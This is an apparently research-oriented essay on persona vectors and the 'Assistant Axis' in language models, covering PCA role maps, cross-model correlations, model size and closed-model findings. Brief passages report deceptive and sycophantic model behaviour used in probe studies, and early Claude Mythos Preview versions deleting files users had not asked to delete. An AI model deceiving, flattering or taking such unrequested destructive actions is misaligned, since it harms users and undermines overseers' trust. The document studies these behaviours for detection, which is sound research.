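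Their main model was Llama 3.2 3B. For deception, they used the eight deceptive and seven honest roles described earlier, with two system prompts per role and ten questions about what to disclose. The deceptive roles, such as spin doctor and gatekeeper, mislead mostly by leaving things out. For sycophancy, they used five agreeable roles, such as flatterer, and five critical ones, such as skeptic, with 12 questions. PCA on the layer 14 role vectors separated agreeable from critical roles along PC1, as it had separated deceptive from honest roles.

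The researchers then applied the directions to ten datasets from other researchers, five on deception and five on sycophancy. In one set of tests, they scored responses by their position along a single direction, without training a probe. The contrast vector and PC1 both distinguished harmful from harmless responses better than chance and more consistently than later components did. PCA did not use the datasets' labels, but the researchers needed to know which roles were harmful when they wrote the list of roles.

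In another set of tests, probes were trained on one dataset and applied to another. Some probes used the full activations, and others used only positions on the first three persona components. The persona probes did better on most pairs of different datasets, but sometimes worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, as one would expect if the components left out features specific to a dataset. This pattern was clearest for sycophancy, where the datasets fell into two clusters. The full-activation probes worked well within each cluster but poorly across them, and the persona components helped mainly with transfer between clusters.

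A third axis, which combined the deceptive and sycophantic roles, improved transfer on many pairs across the ten datasets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had done worst. Mahadik and Skapars also report broadly similar results for Llama 3 8B.

Part of the improvement could come from giving the probe fewer inputs. The smallest training set had 84 examples, and a probe with thousands of inputs can easily fit accidental patterns in so few. Mahadik and Skapars included two controls to test this. One replaced the persona components with a random subspace, which reduces the number of inputs without using any information about personas. The other used principal components of the dataset's own activations, which keep the directions that vary most in that dataset. If the persona components outperform both, the benefit must come from something more specific than having fewer inputs.

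The controls were well chosen, but the researchers present the comparisons in heat maps and summary plots without stating an average margin in the text. In the separate deception and sycophancy tests, the random subspace had only one dimension, while the probes they describe used three persona components. A fair random control would also have three. The researchers had tried several other families of deceptive roles before choosing the ones they used. If results on the ten datasets influenced that choice, the datasets were not entirely new to the method.

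Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters of behaviour are distinct persona states or "artifacts of how we construct the persona axis". They doubt the structure more than the existence of a usable signal, since a direction that reflected only their prompts would be unlikely to work on datasets with other prompts and subjects. The datasets' labels also test whether the direction's name is accurate, because they define deception and sycophancy independently of the role list.

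The Assistant Axis has not yet been shown to predict how closely people think a response resembles a model's default Assistant. To test this, researchers could ask people to rate that resemblance for responses from existing datasets, then check whether the axis predicts the ratings better than the second principal component, random directions and a direction for professional language. The datasets would need to include unusual cases, such as a cold, professional refusal to help.

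## What agreement between models proves

The steering and prediction tests examine one model at a time, so the case for an axis common to language models depends on comparing them. When Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B played the same 275 roles, their first principal components arranged the roles in much the same way. The correlations are high, but they could have several causes, some of which have little to do with the models.

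### Comparing role loadings

Since activations in different models have no common coordinates, researchers compare role loadings instead. If role $r$ has loading $a_r$ in one model and $b_r$ in another, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_r (a_r-\bar a)(b_r-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_r (a_r-\bar a)^2\,\sum_r (b_r-\bar b)^2}}$$

Only the size of $\rho$ matters, because the sign of a component is arbitrary. *The Assistant Axis* gives these results for roles and for the separate map of 240 traits:

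| Component | Qwen with Llama | Gemma with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Role PC1 | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 |
| Role PC2 | 0.89 | Below 0.61 |
| Role PC3 | 0.56 | Near zero |
| Trait PC1 | Above 0.81 | Above 0.81 (0.93 with Qwen) |
| Trait PC2 | 0.86 | Above 0.70 |
| Trait PC3 | 0.91 | Above 0.72 |

A correlation of 0.92 means that one model's loadings predict 85% of the variance in another's. For 0.56, the figure is 31%.

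This calculation does not include the default Assistant, so two models could correlate at 0.92 even if the default were at the end of PC1 in one and in the middle in the other. The correlations show only that the roles fall in a similar order, although Beckmann and Butlin cite them as evidence that the assistant axis is consistent across the three models. The Assistant's position near one end is a separate finding in each model.

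Chance can't explain the result. If the loadings of 275 roles were unrelated, their correlation would fall within 0.12 of zero about 95% of the time. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) makes a similar comparison for factors. It used prompts and further training to make 73 to 89 versions of each of three models, then looked for groups of traits that varied together. Each model's three factors matched the consensus of the other two at 0.92 or more, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The 95th percentile for random data was 0.58, so a moderate match would have meant little. However, random data don't contain distinct kinds of role, such as professions and ghosts, and a broad division between kinds can produce a high correlation without much detailed agreement.

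### How a coarse split raises the correlation

Suppose half of the roles are professional and half are fantastical, and the two groups' average loadings are a distance $d$ apart in both models. Within each group, loadings have a variance of 1, but the differences in one model are unrelated to those in the other. The split adds $d^2/4$ to each model's variance and to the covariance between the models. The differences within groups add 1 to each variance and nothing to the covariance, so

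$$\rho = \frac{d^2/4}{d^2/4 + 1}$$

This gives 0.80 at $d = 4$ and 0.92 at $d = 7$. Two models could therefore reach 0.92 even if one places a lawyer closer to the Assistant end than an engineer and the other does the reverse.

A distance of seven standard deviations is extreme, since it would leave a wide empty gap between the groups. It is more likely that the models agree partly on the split and partly on the order within each group. If the correlation within groups is $w$, the formula becomes

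$$\rho = \frac{d^2/4 + w}{d^2/4 + 1}$$

An overall correlation of 0.92 then implies the following:

| Distance between groups | Correlation within groups |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.20 |

Two bell-shaped groups of equal size merge into a single hump when $d$ is 2 or less. So if the real loadings formed one hump, the models would have to agree on much more than the split.

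### Checking agreement within groups

A better check would measure $w$ directly. People who haven't seen the loadings could sort the roles into groups such as professions, fantastical beings and ordinary people with no special expertise. Researchers would then calculate the correlation between models within each group. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) uses similar reasoning to compare two personas within a model. "Lawyer" stays close to "attorney" under either persona, so the paper studies the differences between the two sets of representations instead of their overall similarity.

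Even two runs of the same model don't agree perfectly, so the within-group correlations would need to be compared with the highest value that noise allows. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* includes a check of this kind for the Assistant Axis in Qwen 3 32B. The axes from two English runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. If the true English and Swahili axes were identical, noise alone would lower the similarity between them to about $\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886}$, or 0.93. The measured similarity was 0.378, so most of the difference is real. The same calculation for role loadings would show whether a within-group correlation of 0.6 was a serious disagreement or close to the maximum.

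The published lists of extreme roles offer a rough substitute. At the Assistant end of PC1, the top five roles in Qwen and Llama have three in common: evaluator, reviewer and consultant. If the models agreed only on which half of the 275 roles belonged at that end, two lists of five would share about 0.2 roles on average, and the chance of sharing three or more would be less than one in a thousand. The models therefore seem likely to agree in some detail at that end, though an evaluator and a reviewer are almost the same character. At the opposite end, the lists have no roles in common.

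The correlation between Qwen and Llama is slightly lower on PC2 than on PC1, but the extreme roles match better. Six of the ten are the same, including swarm and hive at one end and teenager and amateur at the other. This would be expected if a broad split accounted for more of the agreement on PC1 than on PC2. Five roles from each end are too few to establish that for several hundred role vectors, but the full loadings could.

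### What else the models have in common

The models share much more than a possible inner structure, and the different things they share have different implications:

| Shared by the models | How it could raise the correlation | What the agreement would then be |
|---|---|---|
| Role list | Gives every model the same broad contrasts | Artifact |
| System prompts | Give every model Claude's idea of each role | Artifact |
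| The 240 questions | Put every character in the same situation | Artifact |
| Judge and filter | Apply the same rule for keeping and separating responses | Artifact |
| Overlapping pre-training text | Teaches the models how people write ghosts and consultants | Real but unsurprising convergence |
| Training on other models' outputs | Gives the models a common example of an assistant | Real similarity, partly copied |

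Researchers could test whether the agreement is an artifact of shared materials by giving each model different materials for the same roles. An artifact should weaken, while similarity learned in training should remain. For example, Gemma could play the roles with prompts and questions from one author, and Llama with those from another, with a different judge for each. Researchers would still match the loadings by role name. If the correlation stayed near 0.92, the particular prompts, questions and judge could not be the main cause.

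This test would not remove the influence of the role list. The 75 social roles that Qin and colleagues used also produced close agreement between models, but on a different contrast, social scale. In both Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the roles' positions on the Granularity Axis match their levels of social scale so closely that the two models' rankings must have a correlation of at least 0.79. Agreement between models therefore can't show which contrast is the main one.

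Training on other models' outputs, often called distillation, is harder to assess. The three models' default Assistants might be alike because the models learned from the same chatbot's answers, and the correlations can't show whether they did. However, chatbot answers mostly feature the default Assistant, so they could teach a model how a consultant talks but much less about how a hermit differs from a leviathan. Distillation should therefore increase agreement mainly near the Assistant end of PC1, where the extreme roles of Qwen and Llama overlap. Other explanations also predict this overlap, including the similarity between the evaluator and reviewer roles.

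Base Gemma has a similar PC1, which is some evidence that post-training alone does not explain the agreement, although pre-training text can also contain chatbot answers. A controlled experiment would be to train copies of one base model on answers from different chatbots. If distillation matters, each copy's role loadings should move towards those of the chatbot whose answers it was trained on.

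### The missing text baseline

A simpler test would use a text-embedding model in place of the three models. It turns a passage into a single vector, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. Researchers could embed the description of each of the 275 roles, run PCA on the vectors and correlate the role loadings with those from Gemma, Qwen and Llama. They could also embed the responses, average the vectors for each role and repeat the analysis.

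Nobody appears to have published this baseline for role vectors. Its value would come from showing how much agreement remains after accounting for the text. If two models correlate at 0.92 with each other and both correlate at $r$ with the text baseline, the correlation that remains is

$$\rho_{\text{remaining}} = \frac{0.92 - r^2}{1 - r^2}$$

With $r = 0.5$, it would be 0.89, so the text would explain little of the agreement. With $r = 0.9$, it would fall to 0.58.

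If the baseline matched closely using the role descriptions, that would mean the ordering was available before any model played a character. If it matched only when using the responses, that would mean the models had written similar characters, which is a fact about the models even if the text is enough to reveal it. An embedding model has also learned from human writing, so neither version of the baseline is independent of what models learn. But a good match would show that the ordering doesn't depend on having a default Assistant.

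*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) compared short patient histories that ten models wrote for the same 500 personas. Different models' histories of the same persona had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 with the simplest prompts and 0.79 with the fullest. The types of prompt ranked in the same order when similarity was measured with a second embedding model. More detailed shared instructions thus made the models' writing more alike. The high absolute figures are harder to interpret, since any two patient histories may have much in common.

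The closest example of a baseline for activations concerns emotions. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* repeated an earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The first two components explained 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance among 171 emotion vectors, almost the same as the 27% and 14% in Claude. The study then looked at Gemma's static token embeddings, the fixed vectors that the model assigns to tokens before its first layer:

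| Correlation with human ratings | Static token embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Much of the valence structure was therefore present before the model had processed any context, while most of the arousal structure was not. A similar baseline for roles could test whether the professional–fantastical ordering is already present in the embeddings. If it were strong there, agreement between models on PC1 would be weak evidence of how they represent characters. If it appeared only in later layers, the models would have to compute it in similar ways or at least reach similar results.

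### Convergence between separately trained models

Models might represent characters in similar ways even without shared prompts. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) credits Huh and colleagues with the platonic representation hypothesis, according to which models trained on very different data converge on a shared representation of reality. Part of the evidence is that multilingual models represent a sentence and its translation similarly, especially in the middle layers. Similarity here usually means that the same items are neighbours in both representations.

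Later work has narrowed this claim. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a follow-up that found weaker evidence for global convergence, but agreement about neighbours persisted. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) attributes the follow-up to Gröger and colleagues, and notes that part of the apparent convergence may come from spurious correlations. In persona maps, PC1 is a global property of the whole set of roles, so evidence about neighbours doesn't directly support it. The within-group check is closer to a test of local agreement.

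Models may not need training to score as highly similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models 0.612, so training made the models less alike on this measure. A high score can therefore reflect shared architecture rather than shared knowledge. To test for this in the role map, researchers could run the same responses through randomly initialised versions of all three models and calculate how well their PC1 loadings agree.

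Models may also agree because they were trained on much of the same text. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), related concepts clustered reliably in three of four models, but true synonyms did so in only one. The researchers think this result better fits models learning which words occur together than models converging on a deeper level of meaning, though they leave the question open. Similarly, three models could place bards near ghosts because both often appear in stories.

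*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* gives a reason to expect some agreement of this kind. The researchers compared the similarities among 385 pairs of opposite traits in Qwen 2.5 7B with those in human ratings of 2,000 fictional characters, and found a correlation of 0.77. Human writing is a plausible source of this shared structure. But part of the match depended on naming characters from the rated collection in the prompts. On a common set of 220 trait pairs, removing the names lowered the correlation from 0.775 to 0.635.

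If Gemma, Qwen and Llama learned to distinguish characters in a similar way because they were trained on similar human writing, their agreement would still be real. It would be good evidence for a contrast between ordinary professional writing and fantastical stories, but weaker evidence that models organise characters around their own Assistant.

### Common inputs do not force agreement

The components sometimes differ between models, which is the strongest evidence that some of them depend on the model and not only on the study's materials. All three models had the same roles, prompts and questions, but Gemma's PC3 had almost no correlation with the others, and its PC2 correlated below 0.61. Llama 3.1 70B departed from the usual pattern even on PC1.

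The models' agreement on PC1 could still come from the role list, even though they disagree on PC3. The list may contain one contrast so strong that it would be the first component in almost any model, while the components that capture weaker contrasts could differ between models.

Because later components can be unstable, Gemma and Llama might also share a dimension that PCA splits differently among each model's components. To test this, researchers could use the roles' loadings on Gemma's first ten components to predict their loadings on Llama's PC3. If this worked for roles left out of the fit, it would show that the models differ mainly in the order or mixture of the dimensions.

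The trait map gives reason for caution about PC3 of the role map. The same three models agree much better on the third trait component, with correlations of 0.91 between Qwen and Llama and above 0.72 between Gemma and the other two. General differences between the models therefore can't fully explain the poor match for roles, which also depends on the list of roles or traits and on how researchers build the vectors.

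Having all three models read the same responses would also help explain why Gemma's PC2 and PC3 differ from the others'. If the difference disappeared, it would have come mostly from what each model wrote. If it remained, the models would be representing the same characters differently, and their agreement on PC1 would be harder to attribute to the shared text.

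## Model size, training stage and closed models

Results from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B may not hold for other models, even if they match across all three. These are dense chat models released in 2024 and 2025. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues used the largest open-weight models they had the computing power to run. They recommend repeating the work on frontier, mixture-of-experts and reasoning models, which are closer to the products people commonly use.

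### One model per family

Anthropic says the three models were chosen to span a range of families and sizes. This variety makes a shared result more convincing, but it also makes any difference between the models hard to explain. For example, the number of components needed to explain 70% of the variance rises with model size (4, 8 and 19), but the models also differ in developer, training data and post-training, so size may not be the cause.

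Suppose the number of components $y_i$ for model $i$ depends on its parameter count $N_i$ and on its family:

$$y_i = m + b \log_2 N_i + f_i$$

Here $b$ is the effect of doubling the size, and $f_i$ covers everything particular to the family. Even with $f_i$ set to zero for one family as a baseline, three models give three equations with four unknowns, so every value of $b$, including zero and negative values, fits the data exactly. The counts would rise in order of size by chance one time in six. The contrast between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B suggests that training can matter even when size and family stay the same.

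*Many Are My Names* has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. To check their findings from Gemma 3 4B, Danilov and colleagues deliberately changed the model family, the size and the set of sparse autoencoders together. Their central result held in Llama 3.1 8B, which makes it more credible. But the number of features that the Assistant shared with the prompted personas was 30, 44 and 24 at three successive layers in Gemma, and 45, 17 and 10 in Llama. The comparison doesn't show which of the changes caused this difference.

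### The same roles at two sizes

Qin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running their 75 social roles through a smaller and a larger model from each of two families. They kept the prompts and questions the same and used layers at the same relative depth in both models of each pair, such as layer 18 of 36 in Qwen 3 8B and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B. They chose these layers before looking at the results for the larger models.

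| Model | PC1's share of variance | Effective rank | Effective rank without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 52.6% | 3.4 | 12 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 46.0% | 4.4 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.5% | 5.0 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.2% | 8.6 | 25 |

In both families, the larger model has a weaker PC1 and a higher effective rank, which counts how many components carry the variance. A weaker PC1 raises the effective rank almost automatically, so these two changes are largely one finding. The last column separates them. If PC1 has a share $p_1$ and the effective rank is $\text{PR}$, the effective rank of everything else is

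$$\text{PR}_{\text{rest}} = \frac{(1-p_1)^2}{1/\text{PR} - p_1^2}$$

This figure also rises in both families. The roles in the larger models therefore differ more in ways other than the main one, and these differences are spread over more directions.

The ordering by social scale held in the larger models, and PC1 still matched the Granularity Axis. If the 275-role map changes with size in the same way, closeness to the Assistant would still be a recognisable direction in a much larger model, but it would explain less of the variance. Its lead over the next component might also shrink, and a modest change to the list of roles could then displace it as PC1.

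Model family matters about as much as size in these figures. At 8 billion parameters, PC1's share is 10 points higher in Qwen than in Llama. Within Llama, the share is 11 points lower in the model that is almost nine times larger. Comparing only Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B would have shown a higher share in the larger model, suggesting that the share rises with size.

The choice of layer could matter even more, since PC1's share varies widely across the layers of both larger models. Comparing models at the same relative depth is sensible, but the share may peak at a different relative depth in a larger model. Plotting the share at every layer for both models in a pair would show whether the whole curve falls with size.

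PC1's share falls by 3.3 percentage points per doubling of size in Qwen and by 3.6 in Llama. If these rates continued up to a trillion parameters, the share would be about 30% in Qwen and 17% in Llama. If each doubling instead removed a constant percentage of the share, the figures would be 33% and 21%. Both curves fit the two data points for each family perfectly, so the data can't show which is right or how large the error might be. Developers may also change the training data or post-training between sizes. Qwen 3 comes in several other dense sizes, and running the same roles through all of them would be a much better test.

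### From early pre-training to the finished model

Researchers can hold size and family constant by studying one model at different stages of its training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this with OLMo 3 7B, using 17 checkpoints saved during pre-training. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

The researchers described a character called Alex in the third person instead of using a system prompt, then had the model continue a scenario, such as one in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. Each trait had 20 scenarios and five phrasings of the description. A judge model removed text that was incoherent or didn't express the intended character. The researchers computed the contrast vector by comparing texts that showed the trait with texts that showed its opposite.

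The researchers used each vector to steer the checkpoint it came from, and then the finished chat model. They scaled the steering to the typical length of the steered model's activations, because that length changes considerably during training. They also ran controls with random directions and shuffled labels to test whether the steering effect depends on the contrast between the two sets of texts.

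Usable vectors for some traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. The researchers treat 0.22% as a cautious estimate because their method can't find a vector until the model writes coherent text.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, but they could still steer the finished model. This is good evidence that vectors with the right effect on behaviour form early. Their directions changed a lot afterwards, however, so a map of persona space from an early checkpoint could look quite different from the final one.

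OLMo's developers also published versions from three stages of post-training. The first stage, training on example answers, reduced the effect of steering towards impoliteness. The effects of steering towards evil and sycophancy fell only at the second stage, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made little further difference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found broadly similar results in Apertus 8B, a multilingual model with different training data.

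Four traits are too few to map persona space, but researchers could use the same checkpoints for a larger study. They could describe the 275 roles in the third person, build a map at each stage, and record when the contrast between consultants and ghosts becomes PC1, if it does. They could also compare maps from before and after each stage of post-training to see whether training the Assistant makes that contrast larger.

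### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models

Searches of arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no study that repeated the 275-role map on a mixture-of-experts, reasoning or frontier model. The searches did not cover every developer's own reports, so such a study may exist.

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model's size can therefore be measured by its total parameters or by the parameters it uses for each token. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion per token, so it is larger than Llama 3.3 70B by the first measure and smaller than Gemma 2 27B by the second. A size trend found in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, doesn't show which measure to use.

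The standard method would still work, because these models also have a residual stream. At each such layer, the stream changes roughly as follows:

$$h' = h + \sum_{e \in S(h)} g_e(h)\, E_e(h)$$

Here $S(h)$ is the set of experts the router selects, $E_e$ is the output of expert $e$, and $g_e$ is its weight. If the router sent tokens from the pirate role and the accountant role to different experts, the two role vectors would differ partly because different sub-networks had produced them. Researchers could measure this by recording how often each role uses each expert and running PCA on those frequencies.

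*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* measured how widely 1,000 personas spread out in Qwen3-235B, but this doesn't identify the direction in which the personas differ most. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) examines what experts do when a model adapts to its user, not how the model arranges characters.

Qwen 3 32B provides some evidence that the leading component (PC1) can persist after reasoning training, at least when the model answers directly. Its developer had trained it for reasoning, and switching off its thinking mode changed its output but not its parameters. Qwen's PC1 still closely matched those of Gemma and Llama.

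When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers must choose which tokens to average. Suppose the reasoning takes 900 tokens and the answer 100, and two roles lie 10 units apart in the answer but 2 apart in the reasoning. Averaging over all 1,000 tokens instead of the answer alone reduces the distance from 10 to 2.8. A model playing a bard may also plan its verses in the voice of an analyst, and including this kind of reasoning in the average would move every role towards the Assistant end.

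Herrmann and colleagues built their persona vectors using only the tokens after the reasoning. In one example from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, they steered the model towards an "arbiter" persona partway through its reasoning, and it stopped once it had committed to a solution. A direction found in answers may therefore also affect reasoning, though one example can't show how often. The obvious next experiment is to rerun the 275 roles in Qwen 3 32B with thinking switched on and build separate maps from the reasoning and the answers. The parameters would be the same as in the published map, so any change would have to come from the written reasoning.

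### What developers report from inside closed models

Developers can study the activations of their own closed models, and some have published results about personas. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes persona vectors for personality traits and character types. Anthropic built these vectors by contrasting activations from responses in which the model played different personalities.

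Researchers used these vectors to study why early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions during coding, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. They cut off real transcripts just before the action and had the model continue them. Steering towards "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" made the model deliberate more often and act destructively less often. Without steering, activity along these vectors was lower before destructive actions than before harmless alternatives in similar transcripts.

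The researchers also compared the base model with the final one on matching text and found that the vectors linked to rigour were more active in the final model. This is the most direct evidence that findings about persona directions extend to frontier models, because the model was closed and could reason, and the vectors affected what it did as well as how it wrote. The rigour-related traits also resemble those at the Assistant end of the published trait map, such as "methodical" and "conscientious".

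However, the researchers chose these vectors from a large panel because they affected one kind of behaviour. A vector can strongly affect destructive actions while explaining little of the variance among characters, so the experiments don't show which direction would be PC1. The system card also reports that the effects of individual sparse-autoencoder features on behaviour often changed during post-training, so results from one stage of training may not hold at another.

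While studying emergent misalignment, OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o's activations. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features associated with a helpful assistant that counteract the problem. A model with both kinds of feature distinguishes helpful characters from malicious ones, but a few features found by studying one kind of misbehaviour can't show how hundreds of characters are arranged.

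### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders without access to a closed model's activations can still give it the 275 role prompts and study its answers. They could have it complete a personality questionnaire in each role, ask people or another model to rate the answers, or turn the answers into vectors with a text-embedding model and run PCA on those. Any of these methods would produce a map with a leading component, and that component might well have consultants at one end and ghosts at the other.

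Such a map would describe the model's behaviour, and its components may be in a different order from those inside the model. Suppose the roles vary internally along two perpendicular directions, closeness to the Assistant with a variance of 9 and talkativeness with a variance of 4. If the embedding doubles differences in talkativeness and leaves differences in closeness unchanged, the variances become 9 and 16, and talkativeness becomes PC1. In general, if the measured answers are a linear function $A$ of activations with covariance $C$, the answers have covariance $ACA^{\top}$, and outsiders who don't know $A$ can't recover the components of $C$.

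Questionnaires are also limited because developers can train how a model describes itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rated its own circumstances very consistently across repeated interviews. But the concern it raised most often was whether its self-reports were valid, and it often noted that it might answer positively only because of its training. Consistent answers can therefore come from either an accurate self-description or a learned response.

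Behaviour can also differ between products without a matching difference in activations. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If those safeguards blocked some answers from the "hacker" or "virus" role, an outsider would get different behavioural maps from the two products.

Outsiders could also try to estimate a closed model's position on the Assistant Axis from text. Lu and colleagues embedded about 15,000 user messages with a small model and predicted fairly well where the next response would fall on the axis. Outsiders could apply the same predictor to conversations with a closed model, but it would estimate where Gemma, Qwen or Llama would have been after those messages, and they couldn't check the estimate without the closed model's activations.

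Behavioural tests are more useful for checking predictions based on the axis. If a closed model kept its usual persona in long conversations about grief and its own nature, the findings on persona drift would not apply to it in practice, regardless of its activations. If it did drift, the axis would be only one possible explanation.

### Carrying the result over to frontier models

The main reason to expect a similar axis in frontier models is that they also learn from human writing. In a study of emotion concepts, Anthropic argues that a model needs some grasp of people's emotions to predict what they will write, and that the same probably holds for other psychological states. This reasoning should apply to characters too. The close match between the emotion maps of base Gemma 2 27B and the closed Claude Sonnet 4.5 also supports this. The rigour vectors in Claude Mythos Preview show that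 directions for character traits can matter in a frontier model.

However, PC1 weakened with size in both families that Qin and colleagues tested, and frontier models may be far larger than 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B is already an exception to the usual pattern. Frontier developers also put a great deal of work into the Assistant's character, which might set the default further apart from every role. Alternatively, it might make the Assistant's habits so persistent that even the ghost and the pirate share them. Centring would then remove much of what makes the Assistant distinctive. And since people increasingly use these models as agents for long tasks, the persona that answers 240 short questions may not be the one that users mostly encounter.

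A frontier model will certainly have an Assistant Axis, because the formula always produces one. Steering along it would probably change the model's persona, given the effects of similar vectors in smaller models and in Mythos Preview. It is much less certain that the axis would line up with PC1, and the results on model size give some reason to expect a weaker match.

A developer could settle this by publishing only the 275 role loadings on PC1 and the default Assistant's loading, without releasing any parameters or activations. Outsiders could then correlate the role loadings with those from Gemma, Qwen and Llama, and check whether the Assistant is still near one end of PC1.
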